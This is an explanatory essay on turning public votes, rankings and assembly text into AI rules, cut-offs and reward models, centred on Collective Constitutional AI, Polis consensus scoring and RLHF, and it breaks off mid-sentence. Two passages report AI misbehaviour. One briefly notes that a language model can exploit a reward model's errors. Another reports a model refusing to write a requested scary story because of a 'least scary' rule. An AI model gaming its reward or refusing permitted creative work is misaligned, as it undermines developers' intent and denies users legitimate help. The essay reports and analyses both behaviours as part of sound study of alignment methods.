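# Turning Collective Human Judgments into Rules, Cut-offs and Trained Models

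## Collective judgments and the forms a machine can execute

Researchers and companies that build AI systems have begun to collect public opinions about how these systems should behave. These include votes, rankings and statements that many people would endorse, such as "The AI should be respectful." Someone has to convert these opinions into a form that a computer can apply before a system can act on them, because a statement like this gives a program no instructions to carry out.

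Suppose a user pastes a bad poem into a chatbot and asks whether it is any good. The sentence about respect includes no cases, so it does not settle whether a plain "no" would be disrespectful. It also specifies no degree, so the chatbot could soften its opinion with one kind word or obscure it with ten. Most people who want a respectful chatbot presumably want an honest one too, and the sentence does not rank the two for cases where they conflict. A new employee would fill these gaps from a lifetime of dealing with people. A program has to get the missing details from somewhere, and the people who endorsed the sentence did not provide them.

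In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) compare written instructions for AI systems with statutes. They point out that a model given the rule "minimize harm" could take harm to mean only physical injury or also count emotional and reputational damage, and could switch unpredictably between the two readings.

A *collective judgment* is whatever a group process produces before anyone converts it into an *executable form*, which a system can apply to a new case without asking the group again.

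### Four kinds of judgment

Some collective judgments are votes on statements. Participants write statements about desired behaviour, and other participants mark each one "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The votes form a large grid of people against statements, usually with many blanks because few people get through a long list.

To rank replies, a person reads two or more replies to the same prompt and puts them in order. A ranking of three replies breaks down into three comparisons, each recording which of two replies the person judged better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices among chatbot replies. Someone had asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One reply was just the name Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political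 positions can change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The person preferred the longer reply. They may have chosen it for its accuracy, its caution or just its length, but the comparison doesn't record the reason.

A verdict judges a single item, for example that a comment is toxic or a reply is acceptable. Many machine-learning projects rely on annotators, people whose labels or comparisons serve as training data. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, note that annotators' labels can conflict, so somebody has to decide how to combine them. Someone giving verdicts on two rude replies can reject both, whereas someone comparing them still ends up preferring one.

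Members of a citizens' jury or assembly produce agreed text by hearing arguments and settling on wording they can jointly accept. Unlike a bare vote, this text can include reasons and exceptions, but it can also hide disagreement. He and colleagues observe that vague drafting helps lawmakers reach consensus because each can read a preferred meaning into the words. A public assembly writing about AI has no obvious protection against the same problem. Votes on broad statements may have a similar weakness, since near-unanimous support for respect may be partly due to how little the word commits anyone to.

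Statements and agreed text apply to many cases but decide hardly any of them, while a comparison or a verdict decides only one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why developers rely so heavily on concrete cases, which is that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it formally.

### Three executable forms

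A rule is a written instruction for a model or program to apply, and a list of rules for a language model is often called a constitution. The main attraction of rules is that they stay in ordinary language. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers, the paid online annotators behind much training data. But rules need an executor, the model or procedure that applies them to a case and settles conflicts between them. For example, the executor has to use a rule about respect to choose between two candidate replies to the poet.

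A cut-off is the number above which a statement, label or score counts as accepted. Applying it takes no interpretation, since a program only has to compare two numbers. Organisers of a public vote use one to keep the statements with enough support, and a moderation filter uses one to remove comments that score too high for toxicity. The number may or may not come from the group. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that stakeholders could choose such limits together, for instance the amount of measured bias at which a job-application filter becomes unacceptable. They suggest that taking the median of the stakeholders' proposals would curb the influence of outliers and strategic voters.

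The remaining form is a trained model, a function whose internal numbers, called parameters, a computer has adjusted until its outputs fit a set of examples. A classifier estimates whether an item belongs to a category such as "toxic", and a reward model gives a reply a single score. The main reason to train either is to apply it to items that no annotator saw. But a citizen could not learn what the model favours by reading its parameters, as they could by reading a rule.

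Real projects chain these forms together. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, describes the chain used in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). Members of the American public voted on guidelines, and those selected based on the votes were rewritten by hand as principles and then used in training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". OpenAI's 2025 public input project went the other way, from people's choices among replies to written rules. The most common route goes straight from comparisons to a reward model, with no written rules at this stage.

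### How judgments reach a language model

Many of these chains end in training a language model. A developer first pretrains the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with the same title as the survey by Liu and colleagues, gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Instruction tuning, a round of training on sample questions and answers, gets the model to reply.

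After that, developers usually collect people's comparisons of replies and fit a reward model to them. Good example answers are expensive to commission, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct reply. Comparing two replies is often much easier, as Liu and colleagues explain. To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a component that produces one number. Training then adjusts the scores so that preferred replies tend to score higher than rejected ones, most often using the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other.

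Only the difference between two scores affects how well they fit a comparison, so scores of 2 and 1 fit exactly as well as scores of 102 and 101. A single score therefore means nothing by itself, and the scale has no natural zero to separate acceptable replies from unacceptable ones.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the replies, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable. No person has to read these replies. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that having an AI model supply the reward is meant to reduce the need for direct human input, while a limited amount of human feedback keeps the reward tied to what people prefer. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit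 the language model to the comparisons directly.

A reward model is only an approximation, and hard optimisation against it can produce a language model that exploits its errors. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Training maximises

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model),

where τ is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution. Each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/τ).

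If two replies start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1, a τ of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring reply about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a τ of 0.02 makes it about 148 times as likely. A slight preference in the comparisons can therefore become near-certainty in the chatbot's behaviour. The developer who chooses τ decides how much that preference is amplified, whether or not they think of it that way.

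The training recipes of 2026 have more stages than this. Lambert describes long rounds of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and methods for merging several specialist models into one. Preference training is still part of the process, but in his account it mainly shapes style and the subtler preferences that are hard to quantify.

The comparisons can also come from a language model, as in Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic. The procedure, as He and colleagues describe it, has two phases. In the first, the model drafts replies to potentially harmful requests, a separate copy of it criticises each draft against a rule picked at random from the constitution, and the original model revises the draft. Critique and revision repeat for a fixed number of rounds, with a new rule each time, and the developers then train a model on the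 revisions. In the second phase, the newly trained model generates pairs of replies, and a judge model decides which reply in each pair better follows a randomly picked rule. Those decisions replace human comparisons in the reinforcement learning that follows.

The written rule therefore shapes the finished chatbot only through a pattern of critiques and decisions. In practice, "respectful" means whatever the judge model learned it to mean in its own training.

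### Loss and addition

A conversion step f *loses* information when two different sets of judgments, J₁ and J₂, yield the same executable form, so that f(J₁) = f(J₂). Anyone who has only the output cannot tell which set produced it.

Suppose the organisers of a vote keep every statement with more than 70 per cent support. If 71 per cent of voters in one town and 99 per cent in another endorse a statement about respect, it goes on both towns' lists. The first town's list does not show that 29 per cent of its voters disagreed or passed.

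Information can also be lost earlier, when opinions are first recorded as data. Halpern and colleagues describe a population in which everyone is indifferent between two replies, and another in which half the people strongly prefer one reply and half strongly prefer the other. If each person contributes a single comparison, both populations produce an even split, and a developer cannot later use those comparisons to tell them apart.

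Some loss is harmless. Discarding the order in which the votes arrived counts as a loss under the definition, but it probably doesn't matter. Loss becomes a fault when the two sets of judgments would have called for different behaviour, as they plausibly would here. A divided population may want the developer to look for a third reply that both camps can accept, while an indifferent one does not need a third reply.

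*Addition* is the opposite fault, in which the executable form has content that the group never supplied. One can test for it by holding the judgments fixed and changing something else, such as the organisers, the rewriting template or the judge model. If the output changes, the difference came from outside the group. The 70 per cent figure is an addition, unless the town also voted on it. The word "most" in the rewritten rule "Choose the response that is most respectful" is also an addition, because the original statement was a request for respect, not for the greatest amount of it.

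Trained models add much more to the judgments they are built from. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF, on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. Such a reward model will score any reply to any prompt. Halpern and colleagues point out that it therefore has to extrapolate to replies that nobody compared, to prompts that nobody included, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. If annotators disagree and the model can give each reply only one score, the training formula also has to add a way of reconciling their judgments. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes such formulas as implicit aggregation rules, in effect voting rules, which developers often use without asking whether they are fair.

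Every project adds something to the judgments it converts, because a form that covers new cases must contain something that the old cases did not. The people doing the conversion can notice what they add, and what they lose, if they ask two questions at each step. Which different judgments would have given the same output? And what in the output would have changed if somebody else had done the converting? Asking only at the end is too late, because a reward model trained on a judge's decisions cannot restore the 29 per cent whom the cut-off removed, and by then nothing distinguishes the organisers' word "most" from the public's word "respectful".

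## Selecting public statements by a cut-off

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, held the public vote behind Collective Constitutional AI in 2023. Huang and colleagues published the votes and their judgment calls, so readers can trace the process from the public vote to a list of accepted statements.

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, who submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers report an average of 34 votes per person, but these totals give 38. The lower figure probably comes from the raw data, which still included participants whom the researchers later removed as invalid. The researchers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because without this screening,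 people in the pilots had submitted confused or off-topic statements. The screening also excluded Americans who had never discussed chatbots but may still have to deal with them.

Participants voted on a modified version of Polis, an open-source web application for large consultations, and had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. The researchers wrote 21 seed statements so that the first voters had something to vote on, and seven of these were inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They doubt the seeds affected the outcome much, since only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. But at least nine of the 21 reappear, alone or merged with other statements, among the 75 rules in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. The public might have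 proposed most of them anyway, since they include not being threatening and not endorsing torture.

### Moderation before the count

Moderation removed about three quarters of the submissions for reasons other than a lack of votes, leaving 275 statements. CIP moderated alone, using criteria it had set in advance with Anthropic. According to Huang and colleagues, it removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or badly phrased, that asked for something technically infeasible, or that concerned product features. The moderators reworded and kept statements where they could. For example, they turned "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users.

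Removing a duplicate loses no idea, but it does lose the fact that several people shared it. The other criteria required more judgment. CIP removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the chatbot, in 2023, had no means of reporting anything. An assistant with access to e-mail would. CIP also removed a proposal to keep people with a criminal record from using AI. Training a model on rules for its replies cannot control who uses it, so the removal makes practical sense, but the proposal was plainly a view about how AI should treat people. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree with these decisions.

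### Opinion groups and the consensus score

A simple majority vote would let a large faction outvote a small one on every statement, so Polis identifies factions first. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Polis*. It starts with a grid of people against statements, where "agree" counts as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. Most cells are blank, since a person who casts 34 votes on 275 statements covers only about an eighth of them. The software fills each blank with the average vote on that statement.

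The software then uses principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which the rows differ most, to reduce each person's row of numbers to two coordinates. On the resulting map, people who vote alike are close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map into two, three, four and five groups in turn. The software keeps the number of groups with the best silhouette coefficient, which compares how close people are to their own group with how far they are from the others. In this case it found two groups, with 708 and 386 people in the raw data.

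Each statement then gets a score for *group-aware consensus*. With two groups, A and B, the score of a statement s is

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s),

and each further group adds another factor. P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with the statement:

P = (1 + number of "agree" votes) / (2 + number of all votes in the group).

Blanks do not affect this estimate, but passes do, because they count towards the total number of votes. If 80 members of a group agree and 20 disagree, P is 81/102, or 0.79. P is the same if 80 agree and 20 pass. Someone who clicks "Pass / Unsure" because a statement is unclear therefore lowers its score as much as someone who disagrees with it.

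The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate near one half until there are enough votes to move it. A statement with only four votes in each group, all "agree", gets 5/6 × 5/6, or 0.69, which would have been too low for the constitution. Polis partly makes up for this by showing new statements to voters more often.

The formula is stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule because principles that most participants chose would govern the model. If 90 per cent of the group of 708 and 20 per cent of the group of 386 agree with a statement, about 65 per cent of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.18. The smaller group can in effect block a statement, despite being just over a third of the participants.

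That protection extends only to minorities that form their own cluster. If blind users make up 5 per cent of each cluster and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the statement passes easily. Huang and colleagues chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, for privacy and ethical reasons, so their analysis could not have revealed such a pattern.

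### Where the number 0.723 came from

The scores of the 275 statements ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. To set the cut-off, Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in the 58 principles of Anthropic's existing constitution. They ranked the public statements by score, split them into ideas, and went down the ranking until they also had 95. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so fewer than half of the statements were included.

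The researchers had practical reasons for matching the public list to the size of Anthropic's constitution. The training method had already worked with a constitution of that length and density, so a similar one was less likely to cause problems. The match also made the two resulting models easier to compare. But it made the level of public agreement required for a rule depend on how much Anthropic's staff had written earlier. If their constitution had contained 150 ideas, statements with less support would have become rules too. The researchers acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point.

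| Agreement in each group | Score | Result at 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 86%, 86% | 0.740 | accepted |
| 100%, 72% | 0.720 | rejected |
| 75%, 75% | 0.563 | rejected |
| 86%, 86%, 86% | 0.636 | rejected |

With two groups of equal size, the statements in the first two rows have the same overall support, 86 per cent. Multiplying gives a higher score to the one whose support is more evenly spread. The statement in the last row also has 86 per cent support in every group, but multiplying by a third factor brings its score well below the cut-off. When support is equal across groups, a statement needs about 85 per cent in each of two groups to reach 0.723, 90 per cent in each of three, or 94 per cent in each of five.

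So the result depends on how many clusters the software finds. That number can switch as votes come in, especially early on, and Polis changes the displayed groups only after the same new number has come out best at least four times in a row.

If the software had found three groups here, the researchers would presumably have lowered the cut-off until they again had 95 ideas, but some of those ideas could have been different. For example, one statement might have 86 per cent support in both group A and group B, where B consists of two equal halves at 100 and 72 per cent. A second statement might have 85 per cent support in A and 86 per cent in both halves of B. With two groups, the first statement scores higher, by 0.740 to 0.731. If the software treats the halves of B as separate groups, the second scores higher, by 0.629 to 0.619, even though the votes are the same.

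One could also score a statement by its support in the least favourable group, as *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) does for two groups. A statement with 86 per cent support in every group would then score 0.86 however many groups there were. However, this score ignores support in the other groups, so a statement with 100 per cent support in one group and 72 per cent in another would tie with a statement at 72 per cent in both. Splitting a group whose members disagree could still change the ranking.

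### What the cut-off discards

Like the two towns' lists, the constitution does not show how far each statement scored above the cut-off. Its highest-scoring statement, at 0.96, must have had about 98 per cent support in each group if the two groups supported it equally, but it is listed in the same way as a statement that only just reached 0.723.

The cut-off also discards information about the rejected statements. A score of 0.25 can mean that half of each group agreed, or that everyone in one group and a quarter of the other did. The first is a lukewarm response, while the second is a split between the groups that might have called for further discussion. Shared opposition is not recorded either. "AI should be an ordained minister" failed for lack of agreement, but the list would contain no rule against it however many people voted against it, because only "agree" votes can put anything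 on the list.

The votes did not measure how important each statement was to people. Huang and colleagues gave all selected statements the same standing, though they note that some are probably more important to people than others. A rule favouring the "least scary" response therefore has the same standing as one favouring the response less likely to threaten humanity. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that approval alone is a poor guide to meaningful consensus, and that a good method should look for high approval on the issues that are salient in the discussion. Otherwise, an uncontroversial remark can beat a slightly less popular statement on the question that people came to discuss.

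A cut-off handles contested questions worst. One seed statement was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights. Another was the opposite, that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Both missed the cut-off because the opinion groups did not agree on them. Yet the constitution has one rule to encourage the common good and another to respect human autonomy. The public approved of both values but disagreed about which should come first, and the selection captured only the approval. Huang and colleagues say that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model. If a user asks whether to report a neighbour for breaking quarantine, the model may therefore answer the question that divided the voters without indicating that they disagreed.

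The method could not have left out much open conflict, because the votes showed little of it. For each statement, the researchers calculated a polarisation index, which is 0 when all votes go one way and 1 when agree and disagree votes are equal. The median was 0.25, which corresponds to a split of about 87 to 13 if nobody passes. The researchers take this as evidence of common ground that could cross partisan divides.

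The value of such common ground depends on whether people agreed on behaviour or only on words. CIP later used group-aware consensus with several other communities, including Sri Lankan journalists and people returning from long prison sentences. CIP's *Community Models* reports that people easily agree on ideas like "be fair" but find it much harder to define what this means for an AI's behaviour. Vague wording does not necessarily win people over, however. In the group discussions analysed in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, highly ambiguous statements did not attract initial opponents, and they made initial supporters less enthusiastic.

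### Contradictions between accepted statements

Applying a cut-off to each statement separately can cause problems when the statements are logically connected. Suppose three equal blocs of voters consider whether a chatbot should answer medical questions, whether it should give dosages if it answers them, and whether it should give dosages.

| | Answer medical questions | If it answers them, give dosages | Give dosages |
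|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Bloc 2 | yes | no | no |
| Bloc 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each bloc's views are consistent. Voters in bloc 2 want the chatbot to give general medical information without dosages. Those in bloc 3 would prefer it to stay out of medicine, but they think that if it does answer, it should answer fully. However, a majority accepts each of the first two statements, and a majority rejects the third, which follows from them. If the organisers turn that rejection into a rule against giving dosages, the accepted rules are inconsistent. If they leave the third statement out, the other two rules together still require the chatbot to give dosages, which two thirds of the voters oppose.

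Theorists call this the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces it to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on court decisions. Three judges vote on whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it and whether the defendant is liable, and a majority can say yes to the first two questions and no to the third. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes a version for chatbots, in which one majority finds an output safe, another finds it helpful, and a third says the chatbot should not give it.

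*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) recounts List and Pettit's 2002 proof that no procedure meeting certain natural requirements can avoid this kind of paradox. One requirement that causes difficulty is independence, which means deciding each statement only by the votes on that statement. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) describes the procedures that are both independent and consistent as few and unnatural, such as letting one voter decide everything. Once the opinion groups are fixed, a cut-off is independent by design. An and Du suggest viewing constitutions as collections of judgments that ought to be consistent and complete.

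A high enough cut-off does guarantee consistency, but it gives up completeness. Some sets of k statements cannot be consistently accepted together, such as "answer medical questions", "if answering them, give dosages" and "do not give dosages", where k is 3. If all k statements passed a cut-off requiring support from more than (k − 1)/k of the voters, fewer than 1/k of the voters would have withheld support from each statement. Together, these k groups of dissenters would include fewer people than the whole electorate, so at least one voter would have accepted every statement. A consistent voter cannot do that, so the k statements cannot all pass.

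For three statements, the quota must be above two thirds. Each of the three in the example has exactly two thirds support, so they all fail. This removes the contradiction, but the list now contains nothing about medical questions, and a model applying it has to answer those without guidance from the list. Larger contradictory sets require higher quotas. In a set of ten, each statement needs more than 90 per cent support, which few statements on a live controversy will reach.

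Even a consistent list can imply a rule that fails the quota. Suppose the quota is 70 per cent, 80 per cent of voters want the chatbot to answer medical questions, and 80 per cent accept the conditional statement about dosages. Both statements make the list, and together they imply "give dosages". But only 60 per cent of voters may accept both, and if everyone else opposes dosages, "give dosages" gets 60 per cent and is left off the list.

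The cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI was high enough to exclude many contradictions, although the researchers had not chosen it for that purpose. If the two groups' shares of agreement with a statement have a product of at least 0.723, their average is at least 85 per cent. With the two groups weighted equally, at most 15 per cent of voters therefore did not agree with a given selected statement. Across any six selected statements, these voters add up to at most 90 per cent, so at least a tenth of voters agreed with all six. Any contradiction among the selected statements would therefore need at least seven of them. This assumes that the estimated shares are right and would hold if everyone voted on everything, which is a strong assumption because the average participant saw about an eighth of the statements.

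Most rules that conflict do not logically contradict each other. One public rule favours going along with the conversation "without filter", and another favours the response that is least dangerous or hateful. A voter can consistently accept both, but they favour different responses when a user asks for a cruel joke. No quota prevents such conflicts, so a procedure needs a way to break ties. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a selection procedure in which each principle votes for one of two responses, and the response labelled A wins if there is a tie.

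### Weighting statements or choosing a proportional list

Huang and colleagues mention that organisers could drop the cut-off, keep every statement and use its score to set how often it appears in training. This would remove the abrupt change at the cut-off, since a statement scoring 0.72 would count almost exactly as much as one scoring 0.73. It would also preserve some of the margins.

If statements were drawn for training in proportion to their scores, one at 0.96 would come up only about a third more often than one at 0.72, even though the second drew far more dissent. Many draws would also go to statements that failed the cut-off. The average score was 0.64, so the 275 scores add up to about 176. Fewer than half of the statements passed, and none scored above 0.96, so the accepted ones account for at most about 132 of this total. At least a quarter of the draws would therefore go to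 statements that one or both groups did not support strongly enough. The organisers could square the scores to favour popular statements more, but they would then have to justify squaring over another power, such as cubing.

Weighting would not settle the conflict between liberty and the common good either. Training would sometimes favour one and sometimes the other, in proportion to their scores. It is hard to predict from the votes whether that would produce a sensible compromise or an erratic chatbot. The weights also would not measure importance, because people can agree almost unanimously on something they barely care about.

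The other main option is to choose the list as a whole by proportional multi-winner voting, as a proportional election fills a parliament. Bachmann and colleagues include multi-winner voting among the methods they want to bring into AI development. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), Polis looks for statements with high approval in every cluster, whereas a set of several representative statements can give minority groups guarantees even if no single statement is common ground.

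A basic guarantee of this kind covers any group of at least n/k voters who all agree with some statement, where n is the number of voters and k is the number of places to fill. At least one member of the group must agree with something on the final list. Stronger versions give larger groups more places. Suppose 600 of 1,000 voters support one set of ten statements, the other 400 support a different set of ten, and neither side accepts any of the other's statements. With ten places to fill, a majority vote gives all of them to the larger side. Group-aware consensus with a cut-off of 0.723 selects nothing. A strongly proportional method gives six places to the larger side and four to the smaller.

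Such a list preserves the disagreement that a cut-off hides, so its rules can conflict. A parliament split six to four can debate a bill and then vote, but a list of rules has no way to settle the conflict and leaves it to the executor. With the same split, if the training procedure picks a rule at random for each decision, as Constitutional AI does, the larger side gets its way in about 60 per cent of decisions and the smaller side in the rest. Some people would call that fair, but others would say that a chatbot should not switch between two incompatible policies.

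A longer list also lets smaller groups claim a place on it. With 95 places and 1,002 voters, eleven people who shared an opinion could have a claim to representation, even if everyone else found that opinion objectionable. But the basic guarantee applies only if no one in the group supports anything on the list. If nearly everyone agrees that the AI should be respectful, a rule about respect satisfies the guarantee for nearly everyone. A proportional method could then select much the same popular statements as a cut-off, and the dispute about liberty would again stay off the list.

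The method also needs data that Polis did not collect here. To find out which people agree with the same several statements, organisers need people who have each voted on all of those statements. If 1,002 people each vote on 34 out of 275 statements at random, only about 15 of them will have voted on both statements in any given pair. Organisers would have to shorten the list, ask each person for many more votes, or use software to predict the missing votes and count the predictions as real votes.

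## Rewriting selected statements as rules

The statements that passed the cut-off of 0.723 were still in the public's words. They repeated one another, and few were in a form that Constitutional AI could use. Researchers removed duplicates, merged similar ideas and rewrote the results as 75 rules for choosing between two responses. Three people removed duplicates and merged ideas independently, then settled their differences by consensus. Huang and colleagues published many of the statements as they stood before and after merging, so readers can check what changed.

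### Removing duplicates

Moderators had already removed duplicates during the vote, but many near-duplicates remained, including three nearly identical requests for an unbiased AI. Constitutional AI picks a rule at random for each decision, so an idea that appears three times on the list influences about three times as many decisions as one that appears once.

Huang and colleagues removed the copies because they did not know how a long, repetitive constitution would affect training. They also thought the number of copies was partly accidental. Polis shows each participant only some of the statements, so people could submit an idea without knowing that someone else already had. The researchers acknowledge that keeping the copies would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and they are not sure they made the right trade-off.

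The duplicate statements contained information about importance. Someone who types out an idea unprompted probably cares about it more than someone who clicks "agree" when it appears on the screen. The votes did not measure importance, so the number of people who raised a point independently was the closest thing to a measure of it. Anthropic's own constitution kept its repetitions (the word "harmless" appears six times), so its authors' main concerns got extra weight in the model trained on it.

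### Merging similar ideas

The researchers then combined statements that expressed similar ideas. Anthropic's rules were denser and wordier than the public's statements, and the researchers did not know whether this difference affected training. Combining statements brought the public list closer to the style of Anthropic's rules, which had already worked.

One merger combined a statement against racist or sexist remarks, one against encouraging racism and one against discrimination by race or sexual preference. The resulting rule covers all of these points and begins by favouring the response that "least encourages racism or sexism". None of the three statements mentioned encouraging sexism, so nobody had voted on that part, though hardly anyone would object to it.

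Nobody voted on the merged rule as a whole either. Suppose 86 per cent of each of two opinion groups supports each of three statements, which is enough for all three to pass. If different people dissent each time, they add up to 42 per cent of each group, and only 58 per cent accept all three statements. A vote on the merged rule could then score as low as 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34, far below the cut-off. With statements about racism, the dissenters are probably mostly the same people, so the real score would be much higher.

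Other mergers put potentially conflicting requirements into one rule. The researchers combined three statements about kindness into a rule favouring the response that is "most kind, honest, objective, and helpful". Two of the statements also mentioned honesty, but the third mentioned only kindness. When the user with the bad poem wants an opinion, the kindest reply may not be the most honest one. If the rules were separate, the random pick would at least settle which value applied to a given decision, but with a combined rule the judge model has to weigh the values itself.

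Merging also changed how often training used each idea. In the published before-and-after table, about 72 statements became 34 rules. If each of the other 41 rules came from a single statement, the unmerged list would have had about 113 entries.

| Topic | Statements | Rules | Chance of a random pick before merging | Chance after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and honesty | 13 | 8 | 11.5% | 10.7% |
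| Objectivity and lack of bias | 10 | 4 | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Racism and sexism | 3 | 1 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Accessibility for disabled people | 3 | 1 | 2.7% | 1.3% |

The researchers wanted to avoid giving any idea arbitrary weight. But they left eight rules on reliability and honesty and only one specifically on racism and sexism, which raised the ratio of picks between the two topics from about four to one to eight to one. Other rules, against bigotry and for equal treatment, make up some of the difference. Even so, whoever divides the statements into separate ideas also decides how much each topic counts.

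Rewriting also made some statements broader. One participant asked for balanced information that reflected both sides of the political spectrum. The researchers merged this with two broader statements into a rule favouring information that reflects "all sides of a situation". That rule could apply to a question about the moon landing as well as one about taxes.

### From "should not" to "least"

The judge model uses the rules to choose between two responses, so the rules typically take the form "Choose the response that is more X". The researchers found that members of the public were more comfortable with sentences like "The AI should not do X". They let participants write in that form and then rewrote the statements as rules by hand, trying to change as little as possible.

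Rewriting a prohibition as a comparison removes the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses, because a comparison only ranks them. Suppose a user asks for a joke about immigrants, and the model drafts two racist jokes, one milder than the other. The statement "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" rules out both. The rule derived from it ranks the milder joke higher, and training makes that joke more probable relative to the other. The comparison favours a harmless reply only if one of the two drafts is harmless.

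One of the researchers' own seed statements became weaker at each step. It originally required the AI to "never" provide information unless very confident that the information was valid. In the merged list, "never" became "not", and the final rule favours the response "least likely to provide information without high confidence" in its validity.

Rewriting a statement as a comparison can also make it stricter, as with "most respectful". The rule favouring the "least scary" response may have had this effect. When Huang and colleagues asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public rules declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. People who did not want a scary chatbot may not have objected to horror stories on request. The researchers chose this exchange to illustrate a difference between the models, so it does not show how often the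 model refused such requests.

Two of the rules in Anthropic's published list retain a prohibition. One favours the response that most discourages self-harm and includes the instruction "Do NOT choose responses that show users how to harm themselves." The other has a similar ban on advice about unlawful acts. But the judge model has to pick one of two responses, so if both explain a method of self-harm, it cannot follow the ban unless the developers let it reject both.

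Huang and colleagues considered inserting each public statement, unmodified, into a standard template: "Please choose the response that's most consistent with statement X". This would have preserved words such as "never" and reduced the researchers' influence on the text. They decided against it because it departed from the style of constitution that they knew worked. The template would not have restored the prohibitions anyway, because the judge model would still have had to choose which of the two racist jokes was more consistent with a statement against racism.

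### One speed limit, 52 programs

Only one team translated the public's statements into rules, so the project cannot show how different the rules would have been if another team had written them. An experiment with traffic law gives some idea. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented in 2013, Lisa Shay, John Nelson, Woodrow Hartzog and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, according to the robotics news site Robohub.

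A speed limit seems like an ideal law to automate, since the program only has to compare two numbers. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, a sensor recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute. Working independently, programmers each wrote a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets.

The results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. This was partly because the researchers had told some programmers to apply the letter of the law and others to apply its intent. But the law also did not specify how to count offences when a sensor checks a car continuously, rather than at one moment like a police officer with a speed gun. *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), a news report, explains that each reading above the limit could be a separate offence, or a whole run of them could be a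 single offence. A programmer could claim to have followed the law either way, but if a sensor takes one reading per second, a driver who speeds for ten minutes gets 600 tickets from one program and one ticket from the other.

*When logic lays down the law* (2018) describes a similar problem with a regulation on tachographs, which record how long drivers spend at the wheel. Computers enforce the regulation, but its text is often unclear, so programmers rather than legislators end up deciding what is legal. One proposal in the paper is to make the algorithm or its implementation the official law.

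The equivalent for a public constitution would be a second vote, in which the public approves or rejects the finished rules. Huang and colleagues describe no such vote. It would have caught additions such as the one about encouraging sexism, but it could not have controlled how the judge model applied the word "respectful", which is less precise than a numerical speed limit.

### The moral graph

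Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that Collective Constitutional AI found agreement on arbitrary comments, including policies, goals and vague aspirations. Two people who agree with "The AI should be fun" may not have the same value in mind.

They instead collect values in a narrower sense, taken from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A value is a criterion people use to make choices that is not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want it to be open and to be intimate enough for a good conversation. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cares about beyond the choice of restaurant.

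Their process starts with a specific prompt to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about whether to have an abortion. A language model interviews participants about what they think matters in answering it and turns their views into "values cards". Participants then compare two cards and choose the wiser one for that context. Each result has the form

(context, card 1, card 2),

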